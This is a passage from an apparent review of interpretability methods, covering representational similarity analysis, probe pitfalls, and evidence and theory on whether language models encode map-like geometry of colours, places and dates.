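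Researchers can distinguish between competing references by measuring their overlap beforehand, as Halvagal and colleagues did for their maze, or by designing a test in which the references differ, such as a prompt that puts the weekdays in a scrambled order. They can also repeat the analysis with different items. In the pixel experiments, the score between the same two networks fell sharply when the test images no longer contained the pixel.

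### Misleading significance and inflated scores

If a significance test treats distances as independent, a single odd item can produce a significant result. Suppose a model gives nineteen of twenty places on a road the same vector and the remaining one a distant vector, perhaps because its name is rare. If that place is at one end of the road, the rank correlation between the model's distances and the road distances is 0.18. An ordinary test on the 190 distances gives a p-value of about 0.01. Shuffling the place labels gives 0.10, because the odd place ends up at one end of the road in two of every twenty shuffles on average.

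Shuffling tests whether there is any relationship, but it doesn't show how much the score would change with a different set of items. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* uses a bootstrap to estimate that change. The researcher repeatedly draws a new set from the original items, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score each time, leaving out distances between copies of the same item. The spread of these scores estimates the uncertainty in the original score.

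The calculation is harder for a researcher who also wants to generalise to other people or, in the case of language models, to other training runs. Resampling items and runs together counts the measurement noise three times. Resampling only one of them counts it once, so the researcher can cancel the surplus:

V = 2(V_items + V_runs) − V_both,

where each V on the right is the variance of the score under one kind of resampling.

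Some similarity measures also give positive scores to unrelated structures. If all four places were equally far apart in the model, it would contain no layout, yet its linear CKA with the road would be 5/√(3 × 25), or about 0.58. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are also nearly equally far apart. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of such measures rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so wider models can score higher without matching any better. Reporting only the best layer also favours deeper models, because they have more layers to choose from.

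Their correction sets a threshold by shuffling the labels repeatedly and choosing the best layer again after each shuffle. Any result below the threshold becomes zero, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect match stays at 1. They applied this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, represent the world more similarly as they get larger. The apparent convergence in overall layout largely disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far away those neighbours were. Matching neighbours are therefore weak evidence for a shared map, because the distances can still differ.

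### Maps in the small dimensions

RSA can also miss a map that the model has, because the properties that vary most between items have the most influence on the distances. This would do little harm if those properties were also the ones the model relied on most.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this with small networks that read 32 binary digits and reported two independent properties of them. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits had an odd sum. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

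The networks nevertheless used the hard property. When the researchers shifted the layer's vectors along the direction that encoded it, they could flip every answer about the hard property without changing any answer about the easy one. They needed a smaller shift than for the easy property, because the hard property accounted for less of the variance.

Learning order accounted for part of the gap, which narrowed when the networks learned the hard property first. The hard property can also be computed in several ways, which spread its variance over different patterns. Common properties took up more variance than rare ones, and in transformers the properties the model had to report first tended to take up more than later ones. The bias towards easy properties was reversed in some image networks, which represented shape more strongly than colour although colour was easier to learn.

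This bias also affects RSA. Two networks that had each learned hard properties could score as less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones. Cosine and Euclidean distance gave similar results. Plots can mislead in the same way. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of one network, it still identified the easy property perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components.

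An item's position on a map may well be harder for a language model to work out than its type. Whether a word names a city or a food is usually clear from the word itself, but the model may have to combine several sentences to locate a café in an imaginary town. A researcher can reduce the problem by using items of one type, such as cafés. If the score is still low, a linear probe tested on new items may find a map that the overall distances hide.

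### A few oversized dimensions

This problem is more extreme in language models. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five dimensions often dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in the later layers of four early transformers. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 contributed about 99% of the average cosine similarity between random words. Removing one dimension from XLNet's final layer changed the similarities so much that the new ones explained less than 3% of the variance in the old ones.

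Timkey and van Schijndel then set individual dimensions to zero and measured how far the models' predictions shifted. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not have a correspondingly large effect on the predictions. RSA on the raw vectors could therefore have described a tiny part of the hidden state that had little influence on the output.

Some newer models still have this problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B the values reached only 30 to 40, and it took hundreds of components to account for that much variance. Very large values can also occur at particular positions in the text. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging over all the tokens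 gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, even random ones, because the vector at the first token was huge. The researchers had to leave that token out.

Subtracting the average vector removes the influence of a dimension whose values are large but nearly constant, though not of one whose values vary widely from word to word. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore standardised each dimension, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which brought cosine similarity closer to people's judgements of word similarity. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) instead removes the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA.

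When an unrelated third number dominated the distances between the four places, the rank correlation with the road fell from 0.93 to 0. Standardising the three dimensions raised it to 0.77. But standardising can also hide a map, because it magnifies dimensions that contain only noise. A researcher should report several distance measures and explain any large disagreement between them.

### Equivalent codes with different distances

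Two systems can hold the same information and still have different dissimilarity matrices. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction and more weakly to directions up to 90 degrees away. The preferred directions are evenly spaced, but the whole set can be rotated.

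If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, each direction activates exactly one neuron. All four vectors are equally far apart, and RSA finds no ring. If the neurons' preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each direction activates two neurons and shares one of them with each neighbouring direction. The distance between neighbours is now 1 and the distance between opposites is √2, so the order of the distances matches a ring perfectly. Yet a linear readout can recover every direction exactly in both cases.

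The choice of test items can exaggerate or hide this effect. In the example, adding directions halfway between the original four would reveal the ring in the first system too. A researcher studying a map can guard against this by testing many positions and, when the distances do not match, using a probe to check whether location can still be decoded.

### Baselines and noise ceilings

A score means little without something to compare it with. An untrained copy of the model, with random weights, shows how much structure comes from the input and the network's design. This baseline can be strong. In the experiments with binary digits, Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Static word embeddings, such as the FastText vectors that Schiekiera and colleagues used, are another baseline and show how much structure comes from word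 statistics alone.

In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), the upper estimate of the noise ceiling is the mean correlation between each person's dissimilarity matrix and the average over everyone. The lower estimate instead uses the average over everyone else. With language models, separate training runs could take the place of people.

A reference can reach the ceiling without capturing everything important. In one comparison in *Representation biases*, a network trained on easy tasks matched networks trained on several hard tasks better than those networks matched one another. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the easy-task network could therefore reach a ceiling based on agreement between the hard-task networks, even though it could not solve the hard tasks. Some of the variation counted as noise in the ceiling may be useful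 information that each network represents differently.

### Why a similarity score cannot show use

RSA compares hidden states with a reference but does not measure what the model computes from those states. If a researcher randomized the weights in every layer after the one measured, the model's answers would become useless, but the RSA score would stay the same. Improving the distance measure or the significance test cannot change this.

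A model can also use information that leaves no recognisable trace in the distances between its representations. *Representation biases* gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Such a system computes the right answer even though the numbers inside it need not resemble the quantities they encode.

Researchers must intervene on a model's representations to test whether it uses the map. RSA alone cannot identify what to change, because it produces one number for the whole arrangement. Researchers first need a probe or another method to find the directions that carry the map. They should also make changes of the same size in other directions for comparison.

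A reader can use these questions to judge a claim based on RSA:

- Which simpler or rival references did the researchers test, and do they predict different distances for enough pairs?
- Does the match hold within groups, such as cities in the same country?
- Did the researchers shuffle whole items and repeat the choice of layer for every shuffle?
- Does the score hold up with different items?
- How well do an untrained model and static word embeddings score?
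- Do other distance measures give a similar result, including after standardising the dimensions?
- If the score is low, does a probe tested on new items also fail?
- Did changing the map change the model's answers in the predicted direction?

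## Do models trained on text reproduce the layout of colours and places?

Language models reproduce the rough layout of colours and of places on Earth. Researchers know both layouts precisely, so they can use them as a reference for what a model learns from text alone, without direct experience of colours or places. Static word embeddings also reproduce much of both layouts, so researchers disagree about how much a transformer adds to the statistics of words.

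### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used RSA to compare language models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. Its three axes represent lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The researchers used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. They placed each word at the average position of the chips that people had given that name. Eighteen words were common enough to include, among them "red", "turquoise" and "maroon".

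Abdou and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, early transformers trained to restore missing words or detect replaced ones. They presented each colour word on its own, in random sentences from the web, and in fixed sentences such as "the skirt is red". The fixed sentences used the same objects for every colour, so differences in the surrounding text could not create differences between the colours.

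When the words appeared in sentences, each model's best layer correlated with CIELAB at a Kendall's τ between 0.19 and 0.26. For words on their own, the average correlation over layers was close to zero, although one layer of RoBERTa reached 0.33. Shuffling the colours' positions in CIELAB left no significant correlations, so the match depended on pairing each word with the right colour.

FastText's static embeddings scored 0.23 on RSA, about the same as the transformers, even though each transformer could be scored on the best of its many layers. The difference was somewhat larger with linear probes, which were scored by the share of variance they explained minus the share they explained when the colours were randomly swapped. The transformers scored 0.76 to 0.78 with the fixed sentences, and fastText scored 0.72. Abdou and colleagues concluded that models like BERT encode the colour space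 markedly better than simple word statistics do, but their RSA scores give little support for this.

The match also came mainly from broad colour families. In both BERT and CIELAB, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black. Within these families, the order of the distances did not match consistently. Since shared families alone can produce a positive RSA score, these results are better evidence for colour families than for a detailed colour map.

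The match is also weaker for less conventional names. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) used more than 950,000 names that people had invented for colours online, such as "mathematically perfect purple". The match with colour space was low and fell as the names became more subjective, and fastText was again a strong baseline. Yet when the models were given a few examples and had to fill in a comparison between two colour names, they often ranked the right word, such as "darker", near the top, so they had information about how colours relate that the overall match did not capture.

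The same team later used CKA to compare hidden states from newer Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with CIELAB (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*). On samples of 122 English colour descriptions, CKA similarity peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, similarity was highest at layer 0, which holds the fixed token vectors before the transformer has processed them, so processing the words in context made the match with perceived colour worse.

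In the four models tested on the full English dataset, descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", had peak scores of 0.31 to 0.40, while those without one, such as "dull teal", had peak scores of 0.07 to 0.10. Despite the weak overall match, a linear probe on Mistral-7B's sixth layer distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy.

In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) found a later peak when they compared four models with people's judgements of colour similarity. In three models, the RSA score peaked in the intermediate layers and then fell, while in Qwen-3-4B it briefly recovered before falling again. Their prompts identified colours by hex codes such as #9B081A, whose digits specify the amounts of red, green and blue. A model has to combine several digits to identify a colour, which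 may explain why the peak came later. But similar codes often describe similar colours, so some of the match could come from the digits themselves.

CIELAB is also an imperfect reference for human judgement. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* describes a method that tries to pair the colours in two systems using only the distances within each. It paired 91.4% of colours correctly between GPT-4 and people with typical colour vision, but only 4.3% between CIELAB and people, even though CIELAB distances had a correlation of 0.71 with people's judgements. A model could therefore match people's judgements better than its CIELAB score suggests.

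### Probing for a map of the world

Researchers have also applied RSA to geography. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) first compared the distances between countries' representations in two small transformers with distances on the globe. Kendall's τ averaged about 0.2 and was significant for only 5 of 20 countries. Chen and colleagues did not consider this conclusive and turned to probes. Williams considered their intervention on city locations only suggestive.

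Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes on a much larger scale. They collected six sets of names with known locations or dates and ran each name through the Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they took the hidden state for the last token of the name and fitted a linear probe by choosing the weights W that minimise

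‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of A is the hidden state for one name, and the same row of Y gives its true coordinates or date. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the training examples.

They scored the probes on names left out of the fitting, using

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than that has a negative score. The table gives the results from 60% of the way through the layers.

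| Dataset | Names | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

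The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every dataset. Nonlinear probes scored at most slightly higher than linear ones, and asking for a place's latitude and longitude in the prompt made little difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a model could produce these results without a map. Suppose the model's hidden states record only which country a place is in, using a separate direction for each country. A probe could learn France's average latitude and add it whenever the "France" direction is active, then do the same for every other country. The probe's predictions would form a good world map, but the probe would have learned the countries' positions from its own training data.

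To test this, they trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to locate that country's places. The error for a place such as Lyon was the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own was. Random guessing would give an average error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe's training data left out the country. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right spot.

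Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model represents geography and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. They accepted that the model could instead use a hierarchy of categories that cross national borders. A category such as "Scandinavian" would help a probe trained on Sweden and Denmark place Norway. The probes also worked reasonably well on types of place absent from their training data, so the model seems to represent cities and natural landmarks in much the same way.

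### Space neurons and time neurons

To find out whether the models use this information, Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for it in individual neurons. A neuron in a transformer is a unit that responds to one direction in the hidden state and adds another direction to it. They searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's and found some whose activity followed latitude, longitude or date. These "space neurons" and "time neurons" responded to several types of name, and their weights came only from training the model to predict text.

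The researchers intervened on a few of these neurons in Llama-2-7B. When they prompted the model to complete the year in which a famous song, film or book was written, fixing one time neuron at different values changed the decade it predicted. When they set one space neuron to zero, some of the largest increases in prediction error came where the next word was "Europe". Setting another to zero increased the error most in descriptions of tropical climates.

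The time neuron is evidence that the model uses information about dates. The space neurons are weaker evidence for a map, because a neuron that responded only to European places could have the same effect on the word "Europe". Neither test changed a place's position relative to its neighbours. Gurnee and Tegmark nevertheless considered the neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. They concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model", though not a model of cause and effect. They conjectured that models represent places as combinations of reference points at several scales, and that larger models use more points.

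### The static-embedding control

Gurnee and Tegmark knew that word statistics contain geographic information, but earlier studies had used only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static embeddings on their own datasets. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested static embeddings on two of those datasets, the world places and the historical figures, using the same kind of probe and the same split between training and test names.

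Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors in one of three sets of static embeddings: GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. These vectors have 300 numbers each, and averaging them discards the order of the words. The R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B scored 0.87 and 0.78 when Barenholtz repeated the original analysis. (An announcement of the first version, MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, gives static embeddings higher scores of 0.71 to 0.87. That version also analysed 272 cities, which the revision leaves out.)

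Llama-2-7B's input vectors did no better than static embeddings. Barenholtz averaged the vectors for all of a name's tokens, taken before the first layer, and got an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. Most of the transformer's advantage therefore comes from how its layers process the name.

The layers may work out which place or person a name refers to. "London" can mean the city in England or the one in Ontario, and a static word vector mixes all the word's uses. To isolate this problem, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it shares links with. These entity vectors scored 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, against 0.61 and 0.66 for Wikipedia2Vec's averaged word vectors. For year of death they scored 0.80, which was not reliably different from Llama-2-7B's 0.82.

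The comparison favoured the entity vectors, because Barenholtz supplied the correct article for each name, while Llama-2 had to identify the place or person itself. The vectors also came from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that fixed word associations can support most of the decoding, not as a fair competitor to the transformer.

### How much a country label explains

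A high R² for world coordinates is weak evidence that a map is accurate in detail. Suppose four towns lie at latitudes of 9, 11, 49 and 51 degrees, the first two in one country and the last two in another. If a probe predicts 11, 9, 51 and 49, it reverses the order within both countries. The squared errors add up to 16, while the squared differences from the average latitude add up to 1,604, so R² is 1 − 16/1,604, or about 0.99.

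Barenholtz measured this effect with an oracle, which is given each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. The oracle scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, while Llama-2-7B scored 0.88 for both on the same places. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the correct country removed all differences between places in the same country, yet raised its scores to 0.93 and 0.94.

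To measure the layout within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated the remainders. The oracle has no information about this layout. Llama-2-7B's correlations were weak, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, but clearly higher than GloVe's 0.06 and 0.05.

The result was similar for historical figures. An oracle given each person's century of death scored 1.00 after rounding, and one given only the broad period of death (before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later) scored 0.80. Llama-2-7B scored 0.78, and its predictions within centuries had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true years.

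The model may still have a timeline despite this result. The probe's typical error was 95 years, so it usually could not resolve the order within a century, but getting the centuries in order would already be a coarse timeline. Language models can also represent a fine order when a name states the date. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2's vectors for the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve, with a rank correlation of over 0.99 between a year and its position on the curve.

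The oracles have a similar limitation. They show that country and century labels would be enough for a high R², but they also learn from the training data where each country or century belongs. Their results therefore don't show whether Llama-2 represents only the labels or also how they are arranged.

Barenholtz tested that arrangement more directly by leaving out each continent in turn, training probes on the other four and testing them on the one left out. Every representation scored below zero on both coordinates, including Llama-2-7B at −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were missing from the probes' training data, the typical error in longitude was over 140 degrees for both transformers and for GloVe and Word2Vec. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had done better when only one country was missing, perhaps because its neighbours, which often share its language and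 history, were still in the training data.

The failure rules out a map that a linear probe can extend to an unseen continent, but the model could still have a map in its own coordinates. A probe trained without the Americas has no data on how those coordinates continue across the Atlantic, so it could fail even on an accurate map if the map's directions did not line up with latitude and longitude over the whole globe.

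### What the transformer adds

Llama-2-7B still has advantages that R² understates. This table compares the representations on the places and people that have a Wikipedia2Vec entity vector, which are easier than the full set for every representation.

| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
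|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Llama-2's median error in locating places was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors. Even Pythia-2.8B, a smaller transformer, had less than half the entity vectors' median error, although the two had about the same R² score. R² squares the errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can mask a large improvement in the rest. Barenholtz's description of the entity vectors as matching Pythia on coordinates is therefore true only of R².

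Llama-2's hidden states also contain more detail about positions within countries than the original probe showed. Barenholtz removed everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country and trained a new probe on what was left. R² fell to almost zero, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Training probably fitted the original probe mainly to differences between countries, because confusing Portugal with Brazil produces a much larger error than confusing Lisbon with Porto.

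Barenholtz also removed the part of the hidden states that static embeddings could predict. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing the same amount of variance in random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Static embeddings therefore account for part of the order within countries, but most of it remains. Barenholtz points out that richer word associations might explain more.

The transformers also did better on periods the probe had not seen. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five blocks by year of death and left out one block at a time. Llama-2-7B scored 0.19 and Pythia-2.8B scored 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. The transformers' scores are low, but they suggest that these models arrange periods in an order that a probe can partly extend to a new period.

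Decoding accuracy on new names is weak evidence that a language model contains a map, since static word embeddings achieve much of the same accuracy. The better evidence is that transformers are more precise and capture the order of places within countries, which static embeddings do not predict. Static embeddings also cannot explain the results of interventions, such as holding a time neuron at a fixed value or moving a city's hidden state. Barenholtz does not argue that language models lack world models. The largest transformer in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, and larger models may contain more detailed maps.

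Barenholtz proposes testing items whose described location conflicts with what their names suggest. For example, a story could place a town called Osaka in the mountains of Peru. The name is usually associated with Japan, so a model that represented the town near Cusco would have to be using the story.

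## Why would predicting text produce map-like geometry?

Language models develop map-like geometry at least partly because writers tend to mention nearby places, and nearby times, together. Training a model to predict which words occur together compresses these patterns into vectors, whose values along their main directions vary smoothly with location or date. Researchers can derive these shapes mathematically for static word embeddings. The same theory predicts much of the geometry inside large language models, but it doesn't explain how a model processes a sentence.

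### Cities that appear together

Researchers recovered rough maps from text long before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tried to reconstruct the positions of 50 large US cities from samples of three American newspapers from the mid-1990s. They used latent semantic analysis because neighbouring cities such as Memphis and Nashville might never share a paragraph in a small sample. The method treats words as similar if they appear in similar contexts, even if they never appear together. It builds a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph, then compresses each word's row to a vector of 300 numbers. Louwerse and Zwaan computed cosine similarities between the cities' vectors and used a standard scaling method to place the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together.

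Louwerse and Zwaan compared the result with the real map using a two-dimensional version of the correlation coefficient. The correlation was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which could have produced the match. But when they counted how often two city names occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text, the correlation was still 0.32.

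Twenty-eight students from the Memphis area marked the same cities on a blank sheet, and their average positions scored 0.56. The *Wall Street Journal* came close to that score, but the gap was larger on the individual axes. The students' correlations were 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude, while the best newspaper correlations were 0.61 and 0.44.

This method cannot tell north from south, because flipping a map leaves every distance the same. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, got around the problem by using the vectors for the compass words themselves:

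language-based latitude = cos(city, "North") − cos(city, "South").

One study used fastText embeddings in eight languages to estimate the positions of 25 European capitals, calculating latitude from the words "North" and "South" and longitude from "East" and "West". Real latitude explained 24% of the variation in estimated latitude, and real longitude explained 10% of the variation in estimated longitude. Word statistics therefore contain some information about direction, but the resulting map is badly distorted.

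Gatti and colleagues then tested whether people's judgements have similar distortions. In one experiment, 43 Italian students saw the names of two Italian cities and chose the more northern one. The real difference in latitude was the better predictor of their accuracy, but the language-based difference was the better predictor of their speed. In another experiment, 41 students saw a dot on a blank map of Italy and chose which of two cities it marked. The pattern was the same, although language's advantage in predicting speed was barely above the customary threshold, and neither predictor explained more than about 2% of the variation in speed. The results suggest that word associations affect how easily people compare cities. They are weaker evidence that people misplace the same cities as the embeddings, because the study used only the size of the difference between two cities as a predictor.

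### From word counts to vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, developed a theory that predicts the shape of such layouts. It starts with a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the two words were unrelated. A pair that occurs together as often as it would by chance has a value of 0. A pair that occurs together twice as often as chance has a value of about 0.67, and one that never occurs together has a value of −2.

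This table is close to what the static embedding method word2vec learns. Word2vec adjusts the vectors so that words that occur together have a large inner product and random pairs have a small one. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) simplifies word2vec's training objective and proves that the simplified method matches the inner products to M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. On Wikipedia text, the simplified method produced vectors very similar to word2vec's.

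The closest match uses the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by M. The factor by which the numbers grow or shrink is the eigenvalue, λ. If φₘ(i) is the number for word i in eigenvector m, then coordinate m of that word's vector is

wₘ(i) = √λₘ φₘ(i).

During training, the model learns the eigenvectors one at a time, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. Embeddings with few dimensions therefore keep only the strongest patterns in the text.

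### Why distance produces waves

The central assumption of the 2026 theory is that, for a set of related words such as the months, Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between i and j:

Mᵢⱼ = C(distance between i and j).

April and June should then have the same value as September and November. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount doesn't change the value. They tested this on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. Pairs of months separated by the same interval had similar values, and the values fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew.

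The assumption has a direct consequence for RSA. If the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly, the squared distance between two words is

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² = wᵢ · wᵢ + wⱼ · wⱼ − 2wᵢ · wⱼ = 2C(0) − 2C(distance).

As long as C falls steadily with distance, words that are further apart in the calendar have vectors that are further apart. The rank correlation between the two distances would be 1, even though the training data contains only word counts.

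To find the shape, suppose the months lie on a ring and x is a month's position. Multiplying a list of numbers by M replaces each month's number with a weighted sum of all the months' numbers. A month that lies a distance a ahead has the same weight, C(a), as one that lies a behind. If the numbers follow a cosine wave around the ring, each such pair contributes C(a) times

cos(k(x + a)) + cos(k(x − a)) = 2 cos(ka) cos(kx).

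The right-hand side is the original wave, cos(kx), multiplied by a number that is the same for every month. Adding up all the pairs therefore only rescales the wave, so it is an eigenvector. By the same calculation, sin(kx) is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The embeddings therefore contain a cosine and a sine of equal strength, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

### Months, years and places

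Karkada and colleagues let the year run from −1 to 1, so two months half a year apart are at distance 1. A wave has to join up with itself at the end of the year, which allows only k = πn, where n is the number of waves in a year. They model the association between months as exp(−distance/σ), where a larger σ means that the association fades more slowly. They also add the distances to the same month in other years, because "January" in a sentence about April could refer to the January before or after. The squared amplitude of each wave, which is its share of the variance before scaling, is then

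aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²), with k = πn.

At σ = 1, this is 2/(1 + π²), or about 0.184, for waves that complete one cycle a year, and 2/(1 + 4π²), or about 0.049, for waves that complete two. The first pair of components therefore accounts for about 3.7 times as much variance as the second. The formula treats the year as continuous. With twelve separate months, the ratio is about 3.5, and the first pair accounts for about 61% of the total variance.

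A plot of the top two principal components therefore shows the months as a ring. A third axis adds a wave that rises and falls twice a year, which bends the ring into a saddle shape. The ring appears only if associations fade gradually as months get further apart. If σ were close to zero, each month would be associated almost only with itself, all the waves would have similar amplitudes, and no pair of waves would stand out.

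Historical years lie on a line with two ends, so the waves no longer have to join up and their frequencies are not whole numbers. The first component rises through most of the period, while the second is at one extreme in the middle and at the other near both ends. Plotted against each other, they form an open horseshoe curve. Further components add ripples. Karkada and colleagues found this curve in Wikipedia embeddings for the years from 1700 to 2020, with kinks at the two world wars. The kinks appear because so many articles discuss the war years that the association between two years no longer depends only on the time between them.

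Places vary in two directions, so the theory predicts a curved sheet whose main components change slowly across the map, for example from east to west. The simple formulas do not apply to the 48 contiguous US states, which are unevenly spaced, so the researchers built a table in which the association between two states fell exponentially with distance, and calculated its eigenvectors numerically. The strongest patterns resembled those in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in the hidden states of the language model Gemma 2 2B. This test is looser than the one for months, because the researchers chose the table's two parameters by eye and compared the patterns visually. They also left out Gemma's strongest component, which separated states by the number of tokens in their names.

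### Why linear probes succeed

Linear probes suit vectors made of waves, because a weighted sum of sine waves can reproduce the position itself:

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The first wave alone gives an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. Two waves give 0.76 and ten give 0.94. R² rises slowly because the position jumps from 1 back to −1 at the end of the year. Historical years have no such jump, and with σ = 1, the first component alone of their vectors would give an R² of about 0.95. Maps need more components than timelines for the same precision because the waves must cover two directions.

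Karkada and colleagues tested this on embeddings for the years since 1900, training probes on half of the years at a time. As they included more components, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate.

The theory also helps explain why Barenholtz's probes placed cities in roughly the right region but ordered them poorly within countries. Slow waves separate distant places and account for most of the variance. The order of neighbouring places depends on faster waves with small amplitudes, which noise and unrelated information can easily hide.

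### Why the circle survives missing data

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, removing that evidence should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In practice they kept the text and set the 144 entries for pairs of months in M to zero, the value for unrelated words. They then made 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a ring in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the values that the researchers had deleted. (They left "May" out when choosing the axes, because it is also a verb.)

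The explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In the researchers' model, the time of year t is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved factor that influences which words people use. Each word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability rises near that time:

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If the season is the only thing that connects two words, averaging over t gives

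P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. The association again depends only on the time between the words, so translation symmetry follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed.

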